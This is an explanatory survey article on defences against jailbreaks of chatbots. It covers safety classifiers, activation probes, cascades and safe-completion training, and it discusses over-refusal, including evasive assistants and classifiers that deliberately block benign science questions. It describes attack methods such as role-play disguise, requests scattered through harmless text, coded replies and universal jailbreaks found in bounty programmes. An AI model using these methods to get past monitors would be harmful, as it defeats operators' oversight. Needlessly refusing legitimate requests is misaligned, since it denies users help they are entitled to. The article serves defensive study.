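# Detection-based and generation-based defences against adversarial attacks on dialogue models

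## What the two kinds of defence do to a conversation

A dialogue model is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. It generates each reply from the conversation so far, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, a neural network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the program picks one. Those probabilities depend on the network's weights, the many numbers adjusted during training. Early models of this type were trained mostly on forum threads and recorded small talk. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini work on the same principle, but they are also trained to follow instructions and can often use tools to search the web or run code.

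An adversarial input is a message written to make a dialogue model produce output its operator forbids. One that gets past the model's safeguards is a jailbreak. Operators have two broad kinds of defence. A detection-based defence flags a message or reply as unsafe and discards it, and the user gets a refusal, a change of subject or another model's answer instead. A generation-based defence changes how the model produces its reply, either through training or during generation, so that the same message gets a safe answer.

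### From insults to instructions

The best-known early attack was on Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft released on 23 March 2016. Tay had the persona of a 19-year-old American girl and learned from the people who wrote to it. Users sent it racist and sexist messages, and it began to post its own. Many of these posts were echoes, because users had found that Tay would repeat whatever they told it to repeat. But Tay also produced offensive answers without being told what to say. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up. Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets, and blamed a coordinated attack. Tay had a crude defence, which gave safe, prepared answers on a few sensitive subjects, such as the police killing of Eric Garner, but didn't cover any others.

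Hostile users were not unusual. Earlier studies cited in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, by Xu, Ju and colleagues at Facebook (2020), found almost 30 times as much profanity when people talked to a chatbot called Cleverbot as when they talked to another person, and suggested that one in ten human–bot conversations may contain unprovoked abuse. Both this paper and *Robust Conversational Agents against Imperceptible Toxicity Triggers*, by Mehrabi, Beirami and colleagues (2022), focused on the harm of offensive language. The second paper showed that fluent, natural-looking messages could provoke a chatbot into toxic replies.

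More capable models brought a second worry, which is misuse for large-scale cyberattacks and bioweapons. Anthropic describes this risk in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page for users of its strongest public models. The jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for one of its leading models, cover biology, violence and cybersecurity. Toxic language also remains a problem. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI replayed past ChatGPT conversations with the new model writing the last reply. Based on this test, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns would break the harassment policy.

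A defence that works well against insults may work poorly against instructions for an attack. An insult causes harm when someone reads it, and it is usually recognisable from its wording. Instructions cause harm later, when someone follows them, and they can be written in the neutral tone of a textbook. Because one complete answer may be enough, a failure rate that an operator can tolerate for rudeness may be far too high for weapons instructions.

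### Where a defence can act

Suppose a user tells a general-purpose chatbot that they are rehearsing a play together. The chatbot plays a retired chemist who has never refused a question. His apprentice has just asked how he made his poison gas, and the chatbot must stay in character and answer in full. The chatbot would probably refuse the same question if asked directly, so the user disguises it as part of the play. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 272 studies of attacks and defences, classifies this technique as "intent concealment".

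The developer's first chance to deal with this message is during training, before the user types it. Training can shift the model's weights so that it is likely to answer a request for poison gas, disguised or not, with a safe reply rather than a recipe. Developers do this with examples of good replies, rewards for safe ones, or attacks generated for the purpose.

A safety classifier, a model that scores a message, a reply or a whole exchange as safe or unsafe, can check the user's message before the dialogue model writes anything. It may need to check earlier turns too, since an attacker can spread a request over several messages that each look innocent. Anthropic runs its checks on everything the model reads, including stored memories, files and web search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. The operator can also alter the input instead of classifying it, for instance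 by paraphrasing the message or adding a safety instruction.

While the model writes, the operator can read its activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes for each token. A probe, a small classifier that reads these activations, can detect that a dangerous answer is under way and stop it. OpenAI added classifiers of this type to the two larger GPT-5.6 models. Steering changes the activations to move the reply towards a wanted behaviour. A third method leaves the activations unchanged and lowers the probability of unsafe tokens just before the program picks the next token.

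The last check is on the finished reply, where a classifier can judge what the chemist actually says instead of guessing it from the request. In a plain chat, this check can still come in time, as long as the operator holds the text back until it is done. If the model can use tools, the check may come too late because, as Hong and colleagues point out, it cannot undo an action the model has already carried out.

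Reviews commonly sort defences by these moments. *GUARD-SLM* (2026), a paper on protecting small language models, separates training from use and divides use into the stages before, during and after the model writes its reply. Timing alone does not determine whether a defence is detection-based or generation-based. A probe and a steering method both work on activations mid-reply, but the probe is used for detection, while the steering method changes what the model generates.

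### Noticing trouble and responding to it

The usual contrast between detection and generation conflates how the system detects an attack with what the user receives afterwards, which are separate choices. Mehrabi and colleagues likewise separate detecting an attack from mitigating its effect, and Hong and colleagues divide the whole field in nearly the same way.

For the second choice, the response that takes the least effort is a canned reply, a fixed message that the system sends in place of the discarded one. Xu and colleagues used one that began "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say." They also tried a non sequitur, a canned reply that changes the subject to a safe topic. The program drew the topic at random from a list of 1,087, so the user who wrote about the play might be invited to discuss paddleboarding.

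A more recent approach is to send flagged requests to a fallback model. When a classifier flags a request to one of the Claude Fable models, Anthropic by default passes it to a less capable model in the same conversation, with a notice and a label showing which model answered. The fallback model has its own safety systems and may also block the request. Some requests, such as attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning, are not sent to a fallback model.

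The last option is for the same model to give a different reply. The main example is safe completion, a reply that helps as far as the safety policy allows. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), an OpenAI paper, describes training with a reward that falls as an unsafe reply becomes more severe and rises with helpfulness, direct or indirect. For the play, a safe completion might give the chemist a remorseful speech and leave out the chemistry.

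Most generation-based defences also contain a detector somewhere, as the table shows.

| Defence | How trouble is noticed | What happens next | Usual label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model (Xu and colleagues) | A safety classifier checks the user's message and the model's reply | Canned reply or non sequitur | Detection |
| Claude Fable safeguards (Anthropic) | Classifiers check the request and everything else the model reads | A fallback model answers, or the request is blocked | Detection |
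| Baked-in safety (Xu and colleagues) | A classifier checks the training examples; none runs in use | The generator writes the safe reply itself | Generation |
| Masking and rewriting (Mehrabi and colleagues) | A toxicity classifier checks the draft reply | The generator tries again with the provoking words hidden | Generation |
| Safe completion (*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*) | A reward penalises unsafe replies during training | The generator helps as far as policy allows | Generation |
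| Stricter limits for flagged users (OpenAI) | The operator flags a user as potentially high risk | The same generator refuses a wider range of requests | Generation, set off by a flag |

Baked-in safety shows that calling a defence detection-based or generation-based may tell a user little about how it behaves. The developer runs a classifier over the training conversations and, wherever it flags the last message or the reply, trains the model to give a canned reply or a non sequitur instead. The trained model needs no classifier in use, but it has learned to change the subject, for example by proposing paddleboarding. A user could not tell its evasions from those of a two-stage model, in which a safety classifier can replace the dialogue model's reply.

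The detector's mistakes also affect generation-based defences. If the toxicity classifier misses a toxic draft, the rewriting method never starts and the user receives the draft. A generator trained on the classifier's labels learns from the wrong ones too. Either method can give a better reply than a canned one, but both still depend on recognising what is unsafe.

### How researchers score a defence

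Attack success rate is the share of attacks that obtain the forbidden output. The rate is hard to interpret because it depends on the model, the attack, the choice of messages and who or what judges the replies. Hong and colleagues also found that a low rate can reflect incompetence, because some disguised requests were too hard for the model to understand. They tested six company-hosted models and five downloadable ones on 100 harmful requests. In 20.3% of comparisons, the downloadable models answered the plain harmful request but gave no harmful answer once an attack had disguised it. For the hosted models, the figure was 4.2%.

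Other researchers report the share of replies judged safe. When every message in the test is an attack and the judge is the same, this share is 100% minus the attack success rate. Xu and colleagues had three people judge each reply to a fixed set of 180 hostile conversations, because a two-stage model looks perfect if the classifier that filters its replies also marks the test. OpenAI reports a "safe completion rate" on difficult conversations, and runs both that test and its jailbreak tests on the model without the outer classifiers. Those scores measure the generator's own safety and give little indication of how often an attack would beat the complete system.

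Defences should be tested on harmless messages as well as scored for safety. A false alarm is a harmless message or reply that a detector flags as unsafe, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items flagged. One baseline filter that Hong and colleagues tested removes listed words such as "bomb" and "kill" from the user's message, which would interfere with a gardener's question about how to kill weeds. Some false alarms are deliberate, and Anthropic acknowledged in August 2026 that its biology classifiers block some very likely benign content as a safety margin.

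Over-refusal is a broader term than false positive. It covers any refusal or evasion of a harmless request, whether the detector or the generator causes it. A model with no detector has no detector false positive rate, but it can still refuse the gardener's request.

Researchers mostly measure the quality of a conversation by asking people to judge it. Engagingness is how much somebody would like to go on talking. Xu and colleagues showed raters two conversations with different bots and asked, "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" Relevance is how well a reply fits what came just before it, and coherence is how well the whole conversation hangs together. Mehrabi and colleagues had raters score both, along with fluency, from 1 (poor) to 3 (good). Helpfulness is how far a reply serves the user's purpose, and it matters more for an assistant than for a companion in small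 talk. A reply can do well on some of these measures and badly on others. A polite refusal of the chemist's speech is relevant and coherent but not very helpful, while an invitation to go paddleboarding might keep a bored user chatting but is irrelevant.

A bot that always evades shows why both kinds of measure are needed. Xu and colleagues imagine one that answers every message by saying it doesn't know how to respond. Its replies are all inoffensive and no attack on it succeeds, so its safety score is perfect, but its over-refusal rate is 100% and nobody would choose it for a long conversation. Even the perfect score depends on a narrow definition of safety, in which a reply is safe if it contains nothing forbidden. The bot would fail OpenAI's tests on self-harm and violence, which also require the model to recognise signs of danger that emerge over several messages and to de-escalate.

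Real defences can also make a model less useful. One filter that Hong and colleagues tested checks finished replies against a list of disallowed phrases and substitutes a fixed refusal when it finds one. It cut attack success substantially but caused a large loss of usefulness on normal questions. Such a loss is not inevitable. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 and gave more help with legitimate ones.

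## The case for detecting and discarding

Much of the recent work on detection comes from developers worried about a few very serious harms, above all help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The two-stage chatbots of 2020 already had a separate classifier, but it was mainly for catching offensive language. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Anthropic, argue for using a similar arrangement against weapons instructions.

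### Why keep the classifier separate

An operator can improve a separate classifier without touching the dialogue model. Sharma and colleagues first tried collecting successful attacks and training the model to refuse them, but this training did not reliably carry over to new settings, such as from ordinary text to computer code. Retraining also changes the model for every user, whereas a new classifier changes only what the system blocks. When the team noticed a weakness in its classifiers, it could update them with newly generated training examples, without collecting any data by hand.

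A classifier also lets the operator choose the threshold score above which the system blocks. A lower threshold catches more attacks but causes more false alarms. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of thresholds for their two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most attacks within fixed limits on false alarms. One limit allowed at most half a percentage point more false alarms on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot logs. Training a generator gives less precise control, even when the training adds a stricter setting for flagged users, as OpenAI's does.

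A separate classifier can also have a narrow target. The team's chemical-weapons classifiers don't flag plans for a bank robbery, which the model's own safety training is meant to handle. Classifiers built from a version of Claude that already had safety training did worse than those built from the same model before that training. The team attributes this to safety training giving the model a broader idea of harm, so that it may treat any discussion of explosives as dangerous.

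OpenAI trains its classifiers separately from training its models to refuse dangerous biology requests, so that the two defences are less likely to fail on the same attack.

A classifier can be useful even if it misses some harmful replies. Sharma and colleagues concentrate on universal jailbreaks because a non-expert trying to make a weapon would need detailed, correct answers to many questions. In their example, the process has 50 steps, and someone with an unguarded model has a 95% chance of completing each one. With the classifiers in place, the person still gets a full answer 60% of the time, but the other 40% of the time gets a half-detailed answer that gives only a 50% chance of success. The average chance per step falls to 77%, and the chance of finishing all 50 steps falls from about 8% to about 2 in a million. These inputs are assumptions, and the team acknowledges that real people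 can recover from a mistake by asking again, but the calculation shows how an imperfect classifier could stop a long project.

### From written rules to a working filter

The "constitution" in the system's name is a list of rules, in ordinary language, that sets out forbidden and permitted content. In the chemical-weapons version, the forbidden list includes obtaining and purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes common medicines, household chemicals and school chemistry. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives the example that recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not.

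The permitted list protects harmless users and also helps the classifiers catch attacks. When the team left out the training examples based on it, the classifiers caught far fewer attacks at the same false positive rate. A classifier trained on few harmless chemistry questions gives many of them high scores, so the operator has to raise the threshold, and more attacks get through.

Language models then turn the rules into training data. A version of Claude trained to help with anything writes questions for each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals. The team creates more examples by translating, paraphrasing and rewriting these in the style of known jailbreaks. It also adds ordinary harmless questions. It then trains two classifiers, both language models, on this data.

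To check the user's message, the system places it in a template that ends partway through a sentence about whether the dialogue was harmful. The input classifier then predicts the next words, which serve as its verdict. The classifier also learns to block any attempt to agree on a code with the dialogue model, whatever the code is for, because a coded reply might get past the output classifier.

The output classifier scores the reply after every token as it streams to the user's screen, and the system cuts the reply off as soon as a score passes the threshold. Checking only the finished reply would be simpler, but the user would see nothing until the reply was complete.

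Each score estimates whether the whole reply will be harmful, based on the part written so far. Training penalises the classifier at every token for disagreeing with the label of the complete reply. The penalty at first depends on the score at that token, then gradually shifts towards the highest score up to that point. The highest score matters in use because once the system has cut a reply off, a lower score later cannot restore it. In the team's tests, this design was less accurate than the template method but easier to run on streamed output.

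A system that stops a reply halfway may already have shown the user something dangerous. To check this, the team took about 10,000 attacks and cut each blocked reply at the point where the stream would have stopped. The visible part was harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of the attacks.

### What the first generation achieved

The team tested a prototype by inviting outsiders to break it. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single attack that worked on all ten questions, even when the team counted answers with half the detail of an unguarded model's. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, which made it unusable as a product.

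An improved version, aimed only at chemical weapons, was far more practical. When Anthropic tested it on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreaks, the classifiers cut the success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 4.4%. The 86% does not describe everyday attacks, since the researchers had kept only prompts that worked on a model without safety training. The classifiers required 23.7% more computation. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant.

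The system that resisted human attackers for a long time is therefore not the one with the low refusal rate. A version that used the improved methods but covered the wider range of weapons is closer to the prototype. It refused about 1.74% of ordinary traffic, over four times the 0.38-point increase for chemical weapons alone.

Sharma and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of the classifiers from that of the model's own training. They replayed a sample of the outsiders' attack prompts against several versions of the system. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and one with ordinary safety training to about 14%. Adding an input classifier lowered the rate to 2%, and using both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%, which removed nearly all the harmful answers that remained after training. The rates without classifiers were low, probably because many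 participants had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the safeguards.

False alarms were more common on questions close to the forbidden subject. On harmless chemistry questions from WildChat, the model alone refused 3.6%, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the classifiers wrongly flagged 26.05% of the chemistry questions, compared with 1.50% on an easier chemistry test. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, so the team attributes the mistakes mainly to a limited grasp of difficult chemistry.

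In February 2025, Anthropic opened a classifier-protected system to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. For the first five days, nobody got detailed answers to all eight. Four people then did, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak. Anthropic estimated that the 339 participants who had passed at least one question spent about 3,700 hours in total. It left the classifiers unchanged throughout, whereas in normal use it could have updated them as attacks appeared.

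### Reading the reply with its prompt

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the next generation of these classifiers. Further testing had shown that attackers could scatter a forbidden request through harmless-looking text, or have the model disguise its answer, so that neither the prompt nor the reply looked dangerous on its own. The first-generation output classifier was especially vulnerable because its input did not include the prompt.

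The team replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It checks the prompt first, then checks the prompt and reply together as each new batch of tokens arrives. The change needed no special training, because the existing input classifier worked well when the team gave it the reply too. The old output classifier was a small model, so having the larger exchange classifier read every reply raised the cost of the safeguards by 50%.

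To reduce running costs, the team built a cascade, in which a small classifier screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. The system can tolerate many false alarms from the small classifier, since they only trigger a second check. In the team's first cascade, the small classifier was about a third of the size of the second and passed on roughly 10% of traffic. The whole system cost less than a fifth as much to run as the single exchange classifier, partly because the team had also made the software more efficient.

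The first stage accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute. If running the second classifier on an exchange takes one unit of compute, the first takes about a third of a unit on every exchange, while the second adds a tenth of a unit per exchange on average. Further savings therefore had to come from screening every exchange with less compute.

### Probes and the problem of judging early

The dialogue model has already done much of the work that a screening classifier needs. To write a reply, it processes the conversation through a series of layers, each of which produces activations. A probe reuses these activations instead of having another language model read the conversation again. Cunningham and colleagues use a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

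$$p_t = \sigma(W^\top \psi_t + b)$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the list of activations from every layer at token $t$, $W$ contains the weights, and $b$ is a learned constant. The sum inside the brackets, $z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b$, is the logit. A positive logit indicates harm and a negative one indicates safety. The function $\sigma$ turns the logit into a probability, $p_t$.

This calculation takes very little compute. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

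In its basic form, a probe is badly suited to a streaming system. A reply of 1,000 tokens gives it 1,000 chances to raise a false alarm, and one is enough to interrupt the reply. The team therefore averages the logits over the last $M$ tokens during training:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

The best results came with $M$ at around 16. Suppose one alarming word gives a logit of 10, while the 15 tokens before it each have a logit of −2. The average is −1.25, so the probe still leans towards "safe". A dangerous passage should keep the logits high for many tokens in a row. In use, the system replaces this average with a running one that gives more weight to recent tokens, so it has to store only one number.

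*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports the same weakness in probes that rely on the highest-scoring token, which can misfire on isolated keywords in harmless conversations. It instead requires evidence from several segments of the text. At a false positive rate of 1%, this improved the detection rate for harmful exchanges by 35.55% over strong streaming detectors.

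Averaging does not solve a second problem, which comes from the training labels. Each label covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to judge the exchange before it ends. Two versions of the play about the retired chemist might open with the same harmless greeting. The chemist then gives a recipe for poison gas in one, which is labelled "harmful", and talks about his garden in the other, which is labelled "harmless". The greeting appears under both labels, so if training counts every token equally, the probe learns to give it a 50% chance of being harmful.

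Cunningham and colleagues deal with this by changing the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. Their version gives most weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=M}^{T} w_t \cdot \mathrm{BCE}\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'=M}^{T} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

Here, $T$ is the number of tokens in the exchange, and $y$ is its label, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. BCE is binary cross-entropy, a standard penalty that is small when a prediction matches the label and large when a confident prediction is wrong. The weights $w_t$ add up to 1 and come from the softmax function, which gives high scores a much larger share than low ones. The setting $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores, and the team used 1.

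In a simplified exchange with two scored positions, the averaged logit is −4 at the greeting and 4 at the next line. If the exchange is harmful, the low score on the greeting was still correct, and the weighted loss is only about 0.02. Equal weights would give a loss of about 2, nearly all of it from the greeting. If the exchange is harmless, the high score on the second line is a false alarm, and the weighted loss is about 4, twice what equal weights would give. The weighted loss therefore barely penalises low scores before harm appears but heavily penalises confident false alarms, which suits a system in which one alarm can stop everything that follows.

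The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks, with every detector set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. Averaging and weighting both reduced the number of successful attacks, and combining them worked best. The finished probe beat the cascade's small first-stage classifier and nearly matched the larger second-stage one, but it also flagged more harmless scientific requests.

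Combining the probe with the larger classifier worked better than using either alone, because the two tended to make different mistakes. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* adds that attackers should find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activations than its final output. The 7,000 exchanges are weak evidence for that claim, since the people who wrote the attacks in them were not trying to fool this probe.

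The final system runs the probe on every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. For those exchanges, it combines the two logits into one score:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Probes weaken one argument for keeping detection separate from the dialogue model. An operator can reuse a text-only classifier with a new dialogue model, but a probe depends on the model's activations, so a new model needs a new probe. The operator can still change a probe without retraining the dialogue model.

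The method has nevertheless spread. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a probe that detects hacking requests and harmful actions by AI agents, with a small extra network that carries information forward from earlier tokens. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a probe that sorts requests into seven types of risk or "safe", and scores the reply for harm and invented facts as it streams.

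### Four systems compared

Cunningham and colleagues had people attack all four of their systems, looking for a single method that would work on eight forbidden questions. The team recorded a high-risk vulnerability when an attack got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| System | Model it guarded | Computing cost (earlier generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
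|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier generation: separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Final system: probe, then probe and classifier together | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the clearest result. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

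The ranking on security is less certain. The systems guarded different models, although the team argues that this matters little because robustness depends mainly on the classifier. Before the last two rounds, the team also replaced four of the eight test questions, gave the attackers sample questions with marking guides, and changed the rewards. The number of vulnerabilities found was also small. Attackers found 13 in 695,000 attempts on the earlier generation and one in 198,000 on the final system, where the earlier rate would have produced only three or four. The three newer systems together had eight in about 993,000 attempts, less than half the earlier rate. That is reasonable evidence that the new designs are stronger, but it doesn't establish which of them is best.

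No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Participants in the bounty programme also found none for the two-stage cascade, but experts working outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The refusal figures need the most care. Anthropic describes the final system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original classifiers, based on the 0.38 percentage points reported in 2025. But that earlier figure was the increase in refusals in a small sample of conversations with a different model, using classifiers for chemical weapons only. The earlier-generation system in the table refused 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third, though this comparison also involves different models. The final system also refused slightly more than the two designs before it.

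### What OpenAI and Anthropic run now

OpenAI also uses a cascade, which Cunningham and colleagues trace to documents that include its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). For biology, the first stage is a fast classifier that checks only whether the conversation is about the subject, whereas Anthropic's first stage tries to identify attacks. If the conversation is about biology, a second model, trained to reason about safety, decides which type of threat the reply belongs to, if any, and blocks it if the risk is high.

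The topical approach should send more harmless traffic to the second tier, which uses more compute, because a student's homework on viruses and a request for a biological weapon are both about biology. Its advantage is that the first tier only has to identify the subject, which is easier than judging intent. A fictional frame may hide what a user intends, but a scene full of laboratory instructions is still recognisably about science, so an attacker would have to disguise the subject as well as the purpose.

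In July 2025, OpenAI reported that its monitor scored 84% on a test set, according to *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong. A year later, it reported that the two tiers together for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of dangerous biology examples and 80.6% of dangerous cybersecurity examples in a deliberately difficult test. These figures do not establish a trend, because the test sets may differ. They also cover only the attacks caught, not the false positive rate at the same thresholds.

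OpenAI still uses the two tiers for GPT-6 Astra, in both biology and cybersecurity, and the first tier now includes classifiers that read the model's activations. For higher-risk uses, activation classifiers also monitor the reply as it streams. When one detects possible harm, the system pauses the text while a separate check runs. If the check finds nothing wrong, the reply continues, so a false alarm at this stage briefly delays the answer instead of blocking it.

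Anthropic's Fable 5 falls back to Opus 5 for flagged biology requests. At Fable 5's launch, Anthropic said that the model's safeguards were stricter than ideal. In September 2026, it again chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at cybersecurity tasks. Fable 5.1's classifiers produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

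## The case for training the generator to answer safely

A classifier can block an unsafe reply, but it cannot write a better one. Supporters of generation-based defences want the dialogue model itself to learn what is unsafe to say, so that its answer to a hostile or suspicious message can still fit the conversation. When the apprentice in the play asks about poison gas, for example, a well-trained generator can stay in character and have the chemist refuse to share the recipe.

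Safety training is also harder to remove than a separate classifier. This matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the classifier. The protection is incomplete, since the same person could retrain the model to comply with harmful requests, but retraining takes more effort than leaving out the classifier.

The argument is stronger for models that use tools, because a check on the finished reply may come after the model has already taken a harmful action. A model with good safety training may never take that action. OpenAI now trains its models on simulated cybersecurity tasks to teach them to act safely as well as answer safely.

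### Why clean data is not enough

A generator learns how to answer hostility from conversations in which somebody responds well to an insult. Removing everything offensive from its training data to make it safer removes these conversations too. A model that has seen few insults should be less likely to produce one, but users will still be hostile, and without examples of good responses the model may echo their insults or agree with them.

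In 2020, Facebook researchers introduced baked-in safety, which trains a generator on examples of safe replies to hostile messages. By 2023 the company, now called Meta, could use hostile messages from real users. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) used conversations from BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta had opened to adults in the United States in August 2022.

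The team classed a conversation as adversarial if the chatbot's safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages. About 60,000 of the 228,000 conversations analysed met this definition. Paid raters judged 23% of the users' messages in these conversations inappropriate, compared with 2.4% of the bot's. In the other conversations the bot's figure was 0.59%, so its replies were about four times as likely to be inappropriate in adversarial conversations.

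Such data can teach a model bad habits as well as good ones. When the team trained a small version of the bot on everything users had written, the quality of its replies fell. The team therefore built a reward model, here a classifier that predicts whether people would rate a reply as good or bad, and used it to label the bot's past replies. The team then trained the generator to imitate the good replies. For the bad ones, it used a penalty called the Cringe loss, which makes each token less likely than a plausible alternative from the model.

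This general feedback improved the bot's conversation but did not make it safer. The team suggests this was because the reward model rates replies on many things besides safety, and some replies it rated as good may still have been unsafe. The team then tried adding different kinds of safety examples when training a 3-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Replies the reward model rated good | Replies rated safe in the most hostile conversations |
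|---|---|---|
| Original small BlenderBot 3 | 83.3% | 64.2% |
| General feedback only | 90.4% | 59.8% |
| General feedback, plus unsafe replies to avoid | 71.3% | 64.8% |
| General feedback, plus a single canned reply for unsafe situations | 39.7% | 99.4% |
| General feedback, plus varied canned replies | 87.7% | 99.4% |
| General feedback, plus varied canned replies and examples of when not to use them | 90.4% | 99.6% |
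| All of these except the single canned reply | 88.8% | 99.8% |

Training the model only to avoid unsafe replies barely improved safety, and the model often became incoherent. The team's explanation, which resembles the objection to clean data, is that the penalty showed the model what not to say but gave it too few examples of what to say instead.

The single canned reply, which said that the subject seemed sensitive and suggested talking about something else, solved the safety problem but made conversations worse. Because it appeared so often in training, with little connection to what came before it, the model began to use it in harmless conversations too.

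For the varied version, the team inserted a name or subject from the last message into one of several templates. If a user had abused a football club's supporters, the target reply might name the club, call it a sensitive subject in this context and suggest another topic. The share of replies rated good rose from 39.7% to 87.7%, with no loss of measured safety. The model still used these replies too often, so the team added harmless conversations in which the canned reply was the wrong answer. That brought the quality score back to 90.4%.

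The safety scores are probably too high. The classifier that scored the test had also selected the unsafe replies for training, so the test would miss any kind of harm that the classifier could not detect. The quality score has a similar weakness, because the reward model had labelled the training data. Still, the same classifier and reward model scored both canned-reply versions, and a gap of 48 percentage points is too large to attribute to flaws in the scoring. The varied replies still changed the subject, so the result shows that a model can learn to evade difficult subjects less clumsily, but not that it can discuss them safely.

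The team also trained a full-size model with 175 billion weights on the feedback. On 213 harmless conversations, paid raters judged 94.4% of its replies good, compared with 85.3% for the original BlenderBot 3. The share they judged inappropriate fell from 1.3% to 0.4%. Meta still kept a safety classifier in addition to the generator in public use.

### Training away evasiveness

Anthropic's early assistants had also learned to give evasive answers. They were trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of replies, a preference model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant learns to write replies that the preference model scores highly. These people had rewarded evasive answers to harmful messages. As a result, the assistants often refused to answer controversial questions, and a single objectionable message could make them evasive for the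 rest of the conversation.

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) set out to train an assistant that refuses to help with harmful requests but always engages with the user and explains its refusals. They acknowledge, citing Facebook's 2020 work, that evasiveness can be a virtue in some settings, but they treat it as a fault in an assistant because it makes the model less helpful and less transparent.

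The constitution in this method is a list of roughly ten principles for training the generator. Anthropic later used the same word for the rules behind its classifiers. The method starts with a model trained only to be helpful. In the paper's example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers ask the model what is harmful about its answer, and it replies that getting into the network would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. They then ask it to rewrite the answer, and the new version advises the user against doing so.

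The researchers repeat the criticism and rewriting several times, choosing a principle at random each time. They then train a model on only the user's original question and the final rewrite, so it learns to give the improved answer immediately.

In the second stage, this model writes two replies to each harmful prompt, and another model chooses the one that better follows a principle. These choices replace human judgements of harm, although people still judge helpfulness. A preference model is trained on both sets of judgements, and reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to write replies that the preference model scores highly.

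Paid raters found the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained on human judgements of harm, but the researchers had told them to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. The ratings are therefore good evidence that the method achieved what its designers wanted, but weaker evidence that users would share this preference without the instruction. The earlier assistant's history also suggests that evasiveness came less from the technique than from what the raters rewarded.

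### Reasoning over the written policy

Constitutional AI trains a model on judgements based on the principles, but the training examples do not include the principles. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a method that teaches the model the text of the safety policy and trains it to reason about that text before answering. OpenAI used this method for its o-series models, which write out a chain of reasoning before their final reply.

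*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes how to train a model to answer safely. Each training prompt belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit behaviour, that has its own written policy. The developer adds the policy to the prompt and instructs a reasoning model to consult it. The model writes reasoning that refers to the policy, then an answer. A second model, also given the policy, removes examples with unsafe answers.

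The developer then removes the policy from the prompt and trains the model on the user's message, the reasoning and the answer. The model learns to recall and apply the relevant rules when they are not in the prompt. A round of reinforcement learning follows.

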